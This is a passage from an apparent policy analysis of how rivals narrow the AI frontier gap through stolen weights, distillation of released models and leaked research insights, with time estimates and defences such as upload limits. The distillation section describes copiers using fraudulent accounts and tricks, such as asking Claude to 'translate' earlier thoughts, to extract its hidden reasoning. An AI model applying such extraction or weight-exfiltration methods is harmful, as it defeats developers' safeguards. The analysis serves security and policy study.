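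### When access ends

A leader may eventually find the intruder or fix the security flaw. Chinese planners in *AI 2027* doubt that they could steal weights more than once. After the rival loses access, the lag starts growing once the last copy is in use. It grows by 1 − *r* a month, as it does after a single theft.

Suppose the rival in the example loses access in month 21, just after it has moved its eighth model. That copy starts working in month 23, with a lag of three months. By month 36 the lag has grown to 9.5 months. It would have been 25 months without any theft and 20 after a single theft at the start. As long as the rival can build on the last copy, it stays 15.5 months closer to the leader than it would have been without theft.

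If speeds are constant, the seven earlier copies contribute nothing to that saving, because where the rival ends up depends only on the last model it took. A rival that stole only the eighth model would be in the same position from month 23 onwards. The earlier copies were valuable while they were in use, and they may have taught the rival's engineers something, which would raise *r*.

The loss of access takes months to show up in the lag. In the example, the lag first leaves its usual range in month 26, five months after the rival took its last model. Two of those months are the copying delay and three are the normal wait for the next copy. Even an outside observer who tracked the lag perfectly would need about *d* + *T* months to see that the copying had stopped.

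### Why copying alone cannot put the rival ahead

Faster copying brings *A* + *d* closer to zero, but a rival that only copies can never get ahead of the leader, because it cannot copy a model before it exists. If the leader stops work, the rival catches up when its last copy starts working, but it cannot advance further by copying.

To move ahead, the rival needs research of its own, and while the leader keeps working, that research has to be faster than the leader's (*r* above 1). Suppose *r* = 1.5 and the other numbers are as before. The first copy starts working in month 2 with a lag of three months. The rival then gains half a month each month and passes the leader in month 8. Without any theft, it would have passed the leader in month 14. By the time the second copy is ready, the rival's own version is already better, so continued access to the leader's models adds nothing.

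A rival that copies from several leaders could have a wider range of abilities than any one of them, although it would still trail the leader in each field. For example, if one company had the best model for hacking and another the best for mathematics, the rival could run copies of both. If it could also combine the two companies' methods in a new model, that model might be better than anything either had built, but designing and training it would be the rival's own research.

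## From stolen weights to a working system: how long it takes

The examples so far used an invented copying delay, *d*, of two months. A realistic delay depends on what the rival wants to do with the copy. A reasonable middle estimate is two months for a first working copy, which only has to answer test questions correctly. For a small team, such as a research group or a hacking unit, the copy must be fast, reliable and able to use tools, and the estimate is four months. For national scale, which means serving millions of people or automated programs at once, the estimate is ten months.

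These three figures are judgments based mostly on evidence from open-weight models. Outside engineers who download a new open-weight model face much the same task as a thief, because both must get a file of weights running on their own chips.

### Moving the file

Sending a file of *S* terabytes at *B* gigabytes a day takes 1,000 × *S*/*B* days. The table below applies this formula to Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes. The rates are invented, and the last column uses a degree of compression that researchers have reached only on small models.

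| Gigabytes a day | Full file, 2.8 terabytes | Compressed file, 0.35 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 days | 8 hours |
| 100 | 28 days | 4 days |
| 10 | 280 days | 35 days |

In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) counts weights as secure against an attacker who almost certainly cannot steal them in under two months. He puts the rate needed to steal weights at about 2 terabytes a month, or 67 gigabytes a day. At that rate, stealing Kimi K3's file would take six weeks. He puts the rate for algorithmic secrets at one kilobyte a month. The two rates differ by a factor of two billion, although he describes the difference as roughly a millionfold. A limit on outgoing data that slows the theft of weights therefore does almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets.

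Anthropic has used such limits on outgoing data since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its report *Activating ASL-3 protections* calls the first version preliminary. The company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would struggle to copy the weights before being noticed. This defence is attractive because it does not depend on how the thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network.

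However, a developer cannot set an upload limit below what its users need. Suppose a popular model handles a million requests at any moment and writes ten tokens (word fragments) a second for each, at about four bytes a token. It would send out 3.5 terabytes a day, more than Kimi K3's entire file. An unreleased model that handles a hundred staff requests at a time would send out only a third of a gigabyte a day. Staff also move code and test results, so the real limit would have to be higher, but it could still be thousands of times tighter than for the popular model. Upload limits therefore suit internal models best, which are also the models a rival would most like to have.

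For popular models, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed in 2024 to compress outgoing text with the help of a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate. In an optimistic case, the text would shrink a hundredfold and the popular model would need to send only 35 gigabytes a day. At that limit, a thief using the whole connection would take 80 days to move 2.8 terabytes. The essay estimated a 25% chance that such limits could cheaply prevent all theft over the network, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful defence. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable models should only answer short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply.

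Thieves can also compress the weights to transfer them faster. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) reported that weights shrink 16 to 100 times if the receiver is willing to retrain the model afterwards to repair the damage. Ordinary compression can't reach these ratios because it has to leave the model ready to run. Brown, Rivera and colleagues estimate that the extra compression could cut some transfers from months to days.

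The evidence is strongest at the low end of that range. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 56.5% on a broad knowledge test before compression and 54.9% after it was compressed to about one bit per number and retrained. The retraining used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. A 7-billion-parameter model, which Brown and colleagues retrained much less, fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at about two bits per number. For larger models, they measured only how closely the restored numbers matched the originals and didn't test whether the models still worked. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger than either model they tested fully.

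The ratios also assume that the weights start at 16 bits per number. Developers often store them in 8 bits or fewer, which reduces a sixteenfold saving to eightfold or less. An eightfold saving shrinks 2.8 terabytes to 0.35. The receiver also has to do the retraining on its own chips, so compression moves some of the delay to a later stage.

Moving the file might take from a few days to six months, with a month as a middle estimate. It would take a few days over an unlimited connection or on a physical drive. It would take six months at about 15 gigabytes a day if the file were uncompressed and the size of Kimi K3.

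### Getting a new model to run

To use the weights, the rival needs an inference engine, a program that loads them onto chips, divides the work among the chips and carries out the calculations. Two widely used engines, vLLM and SGLang, are open-source, so the rival only has to add support for whatever is new in the stolen model's design.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was a good test of how long it takes to turn a model's weights into a working system. DeepSeek released it on 24 April 2026 with 1.6 trillion parameters and a new attention method for long texts. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked its performance on chips from several makers for six weeks.

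| Chips | Early access from DeepSeek | On release day | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | None, according to two people who spoke to Reuters | Worked well in both open-source engines | About five times the output per chip by June |
| Huawei Ascend | Several weeks at least | Worked, and served part of DeepSeek's own traffic | Substantial traffic for a newer, smaller model by December |
| AMD | None, according to the same people | Ran, but too slowly to use | Usable within about a week, a fifth of Nvidia's speed after four weeks |

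The quick start on Huawei's chips followed long preparation. DeepSeek gave Huawei a head start of several weeks, according to *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*, a Reuters story carried by The Standard. *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the two companies worked together over "the past few months". DeepSeek also designed parts of V4 with Huawei's chips in mind, according to Shan and colleagues.

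The same is probably true of Nvidia's chips, even though Nvidia itself had no early access. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) announced on launch day that SGLang's developers had built software specifically for V4's design. They could hardly have written it without seeing the design beforehand. They did the same for V4.1 in September, as LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026) reports. A delay of zero days after release therefore does not mean that the work took no time.

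AMD's engineers were closer to a thief's position. *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, records their progress. The day after the model's release, a server with eight AMD chips handled eight simultaneous requests at 2.4 tokens a second each, slower than most people read. The speed per request rose to 14 tokens a second a week later and 42 by 21 May.

Most of the improvement came from replacing generic code with kernels, small programs that do one calculation efficiently on a particular chip. The work took 31 sets of code changes. SemiAnalysis reports an overall gain of 110-fold, but that compares a server handling eight simultaneous requests with one handling 256. Comparing the highest output on each date gives a gain of about 33-fold. Nvidia's B200 was still about five times as fast in ordinary use, although AMD's chip matches or beats it on most specifications.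 SemiAnalysis attributes the remaining gap to software.

Only Nvidia's chips could run DeepSeek's V3 and R1 on the day they were released, about a year and a half before this test, according to Shan and colleagues. Other chipmakers typically needed months to get new models running, the market research firm TrendForce noted in April 2026. AI coding tools may account for part of the improvement since then. Ben Bajarin, an industry analyst quoted by The Standard, said they were cutting the time to make software run well on new hardware "from months to weeks".

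An older leak shows how quickly the work can go when everything except the weights is already public. Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the weights appeared online in March 2023, and within about ten days hobbyists had the smaller versions running on laptops. Meta had already published the code to run the model and a paper on its design, and the largest version had 65 billion parameters, about a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. RAND (2024), in a report on securing model weights, counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, the second from the French company Mistral.

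### Why a stolen closed model should take longer

RAND lists only two requirements for using stolen weights: enough computing power for inference, and knowledge of the architecture, which RAND considers harder to keep secret than the weights. An engineer could recover much of the architecture from the weights, as explained earlier, but that takes time and may leave gaps.

Stolen weights might not include all the settings a model needs to work properly. Most layers of V4.1, for example, use the last 128 positions of the text in full and up to 512 compressed summaries of earlier text, as LMSYS explains. The numbers 128 and 512 are set in the software, and an engineer could not work them out from the sizes of the blocks of weights. A developer of an open-weight model publishes such settings, but a thief with only the weights would have to find them by experiment. With a wrong value, the model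 might still write fluent text but do worse at long tasks, and an engineer who had never seen it work properly could easily miss that.

The rival also has to do the work in secret. AMD, Nvidia, Huawei and the open-source projects worked on V4 in public at the same time, and anyone who found a fault could report it. The rival's engineers cannot ask for help on a public forum, and a government that wants to hide the theft will assign few of them.

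The stolen model may also run poorly on the rival's chips. DeepSeek adapted V4 to Huawei's hardware, whereas US companies design their models for chips that Chinese companies struggle to buy. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in a Chinese state-run newspaper, Chu (2026) wrote that makers of Chinese chips had to spend substantial time adapting software tuned for Nvidia's. A rival with enough smuggled or rented Nvidia chips could avoid most of this work for a first copy.

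All these problems are smaller if the thief also takes the leader's code, which contains the missing settings and shows the order of the calculations. A small group with the code might have the model running on Nvidia chips within a week. If the thief has only the weights, a reasonable middle estimate for rebuilding the software is three weeks and a high one is two months, though an unusual enough design could take longer. Making the model run fast on the rival's own chips might take another one to thirteen weeks. AMD's month falls within this range, and the high figure reflects the months that chipmakers other than Nvidia used to need.

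### Checking the copy

A damaged copy can run without any visible fault. This happened with V4 Pro on Nvidia's own inference engine, TensorRT-LLM. One part of the engine was written for layers 4,096 numbers wide, but V4 Pro's are 7,168 wide. The program at first stopped with an error message, until Nvidia's engineers removed the check that produced it without adding support for the larger size. The program then ran, but with its standard settings it scrambled the model's internal calculations and produced meaningless results. Shan and colleagues traced the fault and wrote the repair nine days after the model's release.

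The engineers in that case had the developer's documentation, two other engines that ran the model correctly and DeepSeek's own service to compare with. A thief that steals a released model can make some similar comparisons, using the model's published test scores and the public version's answers to the same questions. An unreleased model may have no public scores or public version. The thief then cannot easily tell whether a disappointing answer comes from a software fault, a damaged file or a model that is weaker than expected.

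Checking that the file is complete should take hours. Finding errors that only lower the quality takes repeated tests on difficult tasks, and each error found requires changing the software and testing again. A total of one to four weeks seems plausible, with two weeks as the central estimate.

### Adding tools and further training

A rival that steals the weights of a finished frontier model also gets the results of post-training, the later stage of training that teaches the model to follow instructions and work on long tasks. The rival still lacks the software that lets the model run commands, search files and see the results. It can build similar tools, but the leader trained the model with particular tools and a particular format for requests. The model will probably use unfamiliar tools less well until the rival matches that format or trains the model on its own tools.

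The rival may also want to fine-tune the copy, or to repair it after heavy compression. The software for this can be ready quickly; LMSYS released tools for training V4 on the day the model came out. But training uses far more memory and communication between chips than inference does, and Chinese chips handle it less well. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote in June that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at inference but were struggling with training.

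According to the Shenzhen city government, a team led by Huawei post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 model on 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, adjusting all of its weights (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The claim was reported six weeks after V4's release, so the team needed at most that long unless it had the model earlier, as Huawei did for inference. The reports do not establish that the extra training made the model better. The middle estimate for getting a system working is four weeks, though a team that needs only basic tools might be ready in one week and a team that has to retrain the model could need two months or more.

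### Finding enough chips

Running a single copy takes little hardware. According to vLLM's guide *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a compressed version of the model can run on two Huawei servers, each with eight processors and 128 gigabytes of memory per processor. Four older servers with 64 gigabytes per processor also work. A large technology company or an intelligence agency would already have these, so getting chips would hardly delay a first copy.

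Chips are not much of a problem for a small team either. The eight-chip AMD server handled 16 simultaneous requests at 10 tokens a second in early May, and 256 at almost the same speed by 21 May. A few dozen such servers could support a research group running thousands of automated assistants at once.

The number of chips needed to serve a whole country depends heavily on the earlier software work. Suppose a country wants to serve ten million requests at once (another invented number). This would take five million chips at AMD's early-May efficiency, but only about 310,000 with the software of 21 May. Nearly three weeks of programming would therefore save about 4.7 million chips, more than any country could quickly buy. A model larger than V4 Pro would need more chips for the same work.

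Chinese companies order chips on roughly this scale. Before V4's release, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips, according to the report carried by Khaleej Times. But delivery takes time. *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* (Chow and Chen) reported that DeepSeek warned on release day that it would have trouble serving V4 at full volume until the second half of the year, when Huawei expected to ship its Ascend 950 systems in quantity. In October, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) still said that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

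By 1 December the situation had improved. DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial traffic for V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, users typically waited about a quarter of a second for the first token and then received 138 tokens a second. Most of the input was text the system had already processed and stored, which greatly shortens the wait for the first token. V4.1 Flash also belongs to DeepSeek's smaller, cheaper line of models, so the figures do not show that Huawei's chips could serve a frontier model to as many people.

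DeepSeek's experience shows how long a shortage of chips alone can delay a working system. The company had the weights, complete documentation and working software on the first day, but it still waited between two and seven months for enough hardware. Money was not the main obstacle, since Shan and colleagues estimate that running V4 Pro on Nvidia's best system costs about 16 cents per million tokens of output.

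A rival that already serves its own model could avoid much of the wait by running the copy on the chips that serve that model. This works best if the copy is no larger than the model it replaces. The rival would have less capacity for other work, and the sudden improvement in a public service might reveal the theft. A government could reduce both problems by keeping the copy for its own agencies.

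### Estimates of the copying delay

The table below adds up the estimated time for each stage. The low column is for a rival with a fast connection, the leader's code and plenty of suitable chips. The high column is for one that faces strict upload limits, has only the weights and depends on scarce domestic chips.

| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the file | 1 week | 4 weeks | 26 weeks |
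| Rebuilding the software | 1 week | 3 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Checking the copy | 1 week | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| ***d* for a first working copy** | **3 weeks** | **2 months** | **9 months** |
| Making it fast on the rival's chips | 1 week | 4 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Tools and further training | 1 week | 4 weeks | 9 weeks |
| ***d* for a small team** | **5 weeks** | **4 months** | **14 months** |
| Finding enough chips | 4 weeks | 26 weeks | 52 weeks |
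| ***d* for national scale** | **2 months** | **10 months** | **26 months** |

Adding the stages assumes that each begins when the previous one ends, but engineers could write software while the file was still arriving, and officials could order chips before the theft. The high totals are therefore less likely than the high estimate for any single stage, because they require every stage to go badly, one after another. But the totals leave out attempts that fail altogether. In *AI 2027*, the fictional rival has its stolen model in use after six months, which falls between the middle estimates for a small team and for a national-scale effort.

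The value of a single theft depends considerably on the delay *d*. In the earlier single-theft example, the theft permanently saves the rival 6 − 0.5*d* months. A four-month delay reduces the saving from five months to four, and a ten-month delay reduces it to one. With a delay of twelve months or more, the rival would do as well with its own models.

The wait for chips should be left out of that calculation if the shortage would delay the rival's own next model just as long, because it then doesn't affect whether stealing was worthwhile. The comparison should then use four months, even though the public would not see the copy for ten. The leader also needs time to get from a finished model to wide use, so comparing the rival's nationwide service with the leader's first internal version overstates the lag.

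A rival that copies continuously does some of this work only once. Its second copy can use the tools, tests and most of the software from the first, unless the leader has changed the design. If every stage except the transfer fell to a week, a small team would get each later copy working in about eight weeks instead of seventeen, which is close to the two months in the earlier examples. Moving the file would then take half of that time, compared with a quarter for the first copy, so an upload limit slows a continuous copier proportionally more than a one-time thief.

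## Distillation through public access: continuous copying that can be observed

A rival can distil a leader's released model using only the model's answers, without breaking into the leader's systems. Because the leader can see at least some of the rival's requests, distillation is the best-documented form of continuous copying, with published counts and a few dates.

### How a developer trains on a rival's answers

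The copier first needs access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers go through resellers known as transfer stations. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), these resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, or use access keys stolen from real customers. If a provider requires an in-person identity check, agents may travel to low-income countries to recruit people who can pass it, according to the security policy site Lawfare. Professors, students and programmers use the same resellers, which makes a copier's traffic hard to distinguish from theirs.

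The copier also needs questions. It can write tasks for the skills it wants, or reuse its own customers' conversations. Anthropic reported that Xiaomi, the phone maker, replayed its users' coding sessions through Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as their own models' work and saved exchanges for training.

A model's reasoning is more useful to a copier than its final answers, because the reasoning shows a method that the copier's own model can learn. Claude normally shows only a summary of its reasoning, so copiers try to make it write out the full version, for example by asking it to "translate" earlier thoughts into another language. One developer tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. Most failed, but the developer then used the successful ones on a larger scale.

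In the simplest kind of training, the copier's model (the student) learns to predict the stronger model's (the teacher's) answers one token at a time. If *x* is the request and *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights, *w*, to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\sum_{t} \log p_w(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *p<sub>w</sub>* is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token. The sum shrinks as the student gets better at predicting what the teacher would write.

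The teacher can also help train the student through reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts many tasks and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for this, and Z.ai had it write tasks and solutions. A student trained this way need not imitate the teacher's wording and may find better solutions of its own.

### What carries over

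Distillation seems to transfer coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning well. In its own experiments, Anthropic found large gains in these areas from fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers had collected. Some gains spread to subjects the exchanges barely covered, including hacking and biology. Anthropic did not publish the size of these gains. Kimi K3's weak hacking results suggest that the spread has limits.

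The teacher's safety restrictions do not carry over to the copy, according to Anthropic. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that the copies do not match the full capabilities of US models, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

Distillation also cannot replace most of a student's training. The largest campaign on record collected about 151 million exchanges. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be 0.3 trillion tokens, or about 2% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. A developer still has to build a strong model on its own chips before the teacher's answers can improve it much.

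Distillation resembles continuous copying because the rival keeps its access and each new release gives it a better teacher. Distillation doesn't require moving a large file, so upload limits tight enough to protect the weights do little to stop it. But the rival copies only part of each model, and it can copy only from models it can access. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not open to the general public.

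### What Anthropic and the US government disclosed

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, gave the first detailed counts. The company attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September it described further campaigns by seven developers. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals, which are all minimums.

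| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
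| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – | – |
| SenseTime | – | No count | – | – |

The campaigns varied widely in how many accounts they used. Alibaba's peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Moonshot used a network of 5,380 accounts, Xiaomi used more than 1,500, and Z.ai used 273 for one ten-day operation.

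These figures are rough measures of effort and poor measures of how much ability the copiers gained. Z.ai, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. The counts also depend on how many accounts Anthropic has linked to a developer. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The September total is five times as high and covers a period that overlaps the earlier one by about two months. Alibaba may have sped up in July, or Anthropic may have traced more of Alibaba's accounts.

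Some copying produces no suspicious requests for a developer to count. Anthropic reported that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to US models, apparently to collect customers' exchanges with those models.

On 8 September, the NSA (the main US signals intelligence agency), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning about six Chinese AI companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. They alleged that the companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

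SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the fullest account of the warning. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek's campaign contributed to V3 and R1, and that V3's well-known $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of the distilled data. But most of the US models they listed as DeepSeek's targets, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, came out after the original V3 and R1, so they can only have contributed to later versions. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but presented no direct evidence that it had ordered them.

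The two September accounts are not fully independent. The agencies' example of a fast switch between models matches one that Anthropic had published in February, so the agencies may have relied on the company for it. OpenAI provided some separate support. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs for distillation and had found ways around its access restrictions.

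### China's reply

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce responded the day after the warning. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), its spokesperson said the allegations had no factual or legal basis. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and accused the United States of protecting a monopoly. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

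The ministry's best argument is that US companies distil Chinese models too, and have disclosed this in their own technical reports. The comparison is only partly fair, because Chinese developers publish their weights and usually allow others to train on the outputs, which Anthropic forbids. People can reasonably dispute whether a US company should be able to impose such terms, and the ministry called Anthropic's geographic restrictions unfair. But it did not address the accounts, dates and methods that Anthropic had described.

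Anthropic has an interest in this dispute because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. Outsiders also cannot check its records.

### How long each round takes

The clearest measurement of speed comes from MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was collecting data, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic watched the campaign from data collection to the launch of MiniMax's model, but did not publish how long it took.

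Collecting the data need not take long either. At Alibaba's average rate, a developer could collect 13 million exchanges, MiniMax's total in February, in about eight days. The rest of the copying delay comes from cleaning the data, training, testing and preparing a release. Release dates roughly indicate how long all this takes, but they also reflect the effects of an incomplete copy.

| Chinese model | US model or models | Connection | Months between releases |
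|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (24 April 2026) | Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (18 November to 11 December 2025) | Similar ability, according to DeepSeek | 4.4 to 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 (16 July 2026) | Two OpenAI models (February and March 2026) | Nearest scores on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 (16 July 2026) | Claude Fable 5 (May or June 2026) | Alleged source of training data | Under 2 |

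DeepSeek put V4's lag at three to six months, which fits the dates. Its comparison appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry*.

The Fable 5 claim is the most informative for the lag model. According to SecureWorld, the US agencies said that Moonshot used data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot collected the data, trained on it and released the model in less than two months. That is almost certainly too short to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch, so the data would have gone into the last stages of training. Anthropic's own report neither confirms nor rules out the use of Fable 5 data. According to the report, Moonshot sent most of its requests to Claude's Opus models, and Fable 5 is not mentioned in the Moonshot case.

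A perfect copy of Fable 5 would have been less than two months behind Fable 5's release, but Kimi K3 resembled models more than four months old. Moonshot could therefore have captured only part of Fable 5's ability. A partial copy acts like a copy of an older model in the formula for repeated copying, where the smallest lag is *A* + *d*. With a lag of at least 4.4 months and a delay (*d*) of no more than two, the effective age (*A*) of what Moonshot copied was at least 2.4 months, even if it began on the day Fable 5 came out. Reacting quickly to new models therefore helps a distiller less than it helps a thief who takes the weights.

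Each developer's release schedule adds to the lag that customers see. Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases, so a model that is five months behind at launch and isn't updated will be about eleven months behind when its replacement arrives. The best Chinese model available stays closer to the frontier because several developers release at different times.

### The crackdown as a rough experiment

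If US companies blocked distillation completely and nothing else changed, the amount the gap grew would show how much distillation had helped rivals keep up. But the actual crackdown has been gradual and incomplete, and it coincided with tighter limits on chips, so a change in the gap is hard to attribute to distillation alone.

The US response to distillation began early in 2026 with accusations from Anthropic and OpenAI. A critical analysis from Fudan University recounts that Kratsios issued a White House memo on distillation on 23 April, and that US developers worked together against the practice through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Anthropic improved its automatic detection when it launched Fable 5. With Fable 5.1, it stopped new accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to expose the model's hidden reasoning. In September, US agencies advised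 companies to give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. The Next Web objected that an ordinary customer flagged by mistake would have no way to know.

The early measures had little visible effect. Kimi K3 in July was about as far behind as V4 had been in April, although the two estimates come from different tests. DeepSeek made more exchanges in two weeks of July than all but one of the developers in the February report had made in total. When Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

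Stronger safeguards redirected some of the copying to other models. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to distil Fable 5's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to another US company's best model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic observed that Z.ai's employees chose these models because they considered the safeguards weaker. A copier can use whichever good model is least protected, so one company's safeguards cannot protect the whole US lead.

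Z.ai's next flagship has been delayed, reportedly in part because of better defences, and Ahmed considered a nine-month lag possible. Both may point to a larger effect in the autumn, but they do not establish that the measured gap has grown.

Under the lag model, it is probably too early to look for a clear effect. After a copier loses access, the lag takes about *d* + *T* months to leave its usual range. With a two-month delay (*d*) and 2.4 months between the leader's models (*T*), the effect of a complete cut-off on 8 September would first show up in late January 2027. With Moonshot's six months between releases as *T* instead, it would first show up in May 2027.

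By then, the effect will be hard to separate from that of the November limits on overseas computing power. Chips were already scarce before those limits. In June, Egypt Independent reported that China had not yet approved imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, although President Trump had allowed their export, and that Chinese chipmakers could not produce enough.

Pessimism in China also started before the crackdown. In January, officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu (Z.ai's name in China) said the country had little chance of catching up and blamed US chip controls, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). One analyst suspected them of lobbying Beijing to allow more chip purchases.

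How much a developer gains from distillation also depends on its supply of chips, so the two effects cannot simply be added together. Distillation saves a developer some of the computing power it would need for its own experiments, so it helps more when chips are scarce. But training on the collected answers takes chips too, so a severe shortage would limit the gain.

Comparing individual developers might separate the two effects better than comparing countries. One could compare Z.ai with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, whose founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned the distillation of rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If ByteDance lost less ground than Z.ai over the next year, that would suggest that distillation had mattered to Z.ai. But ByteDance is much richer and can afford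 more chips, so the comparison would need to allow for that.

### How much of China's pace comes from distillation

US officials and companies tend to credit distillation with much of China's progress. Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from US models. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April that distillation lets Chinese companies build near-frontier models without costly innovation. The Chinese companies' behaviour partly supports this view. Alibaba would probably not have run up to 3 million exchanges a day, through accounts that Anthropic kept banning, if its engineers thought the data made little difference.

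Chinese officials credit domestic research. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed the country's progress to technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that Anthropic's accusations were an attempt to hold China back. (Anthropic accused SenseTime itself three months later.)

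DeepSeek V4's new attention method and its ability to run on Huawei's chips are the better evidence for domestic research, because training on Claude's answers would not have produced either.

Not all help from US models is distillation. Anthropic reported that Alibaba also used Claude to build training software and to research model architectures. That is closer to hiring an engineer than to copying answers, and it makes "domestic research" harder to define. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates capabilities that come from China's own chips, talent and data from those that depend on the United States. The second group includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and work done with the help of US models. The paper singles out distillation because it may matter a great deal and is comparatively easy to reduce.

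Distillation probably speeds Chinese developers up substantially, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much. The lag model can be used to calculate how far behind they would be under different assumptions. Suppose they are five months behind when they lose access. If they kept up their recent relative pace of about 0.85 without distillation, they would be about seven months behind a year later. If their pace fell to 0.5, an invented figure, they would be eleven months behind.

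The chip restrictions also lengthen the lag, so if it grew to eleven months, it would be unclear which measure had caused the increase. If the lag grew to only seven months when Chinese developers had really lost access to US outputs and were also short of chips, that would be strong evidence that their own research had been driving most of their progress.

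## A steady leak of research insights

A rival can steal or distill a model only after the leader has built it, but it can learn the leader's algorithmic insights piece by piece, sometimes before the leader has finished the model that uses them. These insights leak through published papers, departing employees, careless conversations and break-ins, so the rival's access has no clear beginning or end. The rival's lag then depends on how quickly insights reach it and how quickly the leader produces new ones.

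### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines an insight as any know-how that helps to train a model, improve it after training, or run it faster or more cheaply. The definition excludes weights and raw data.

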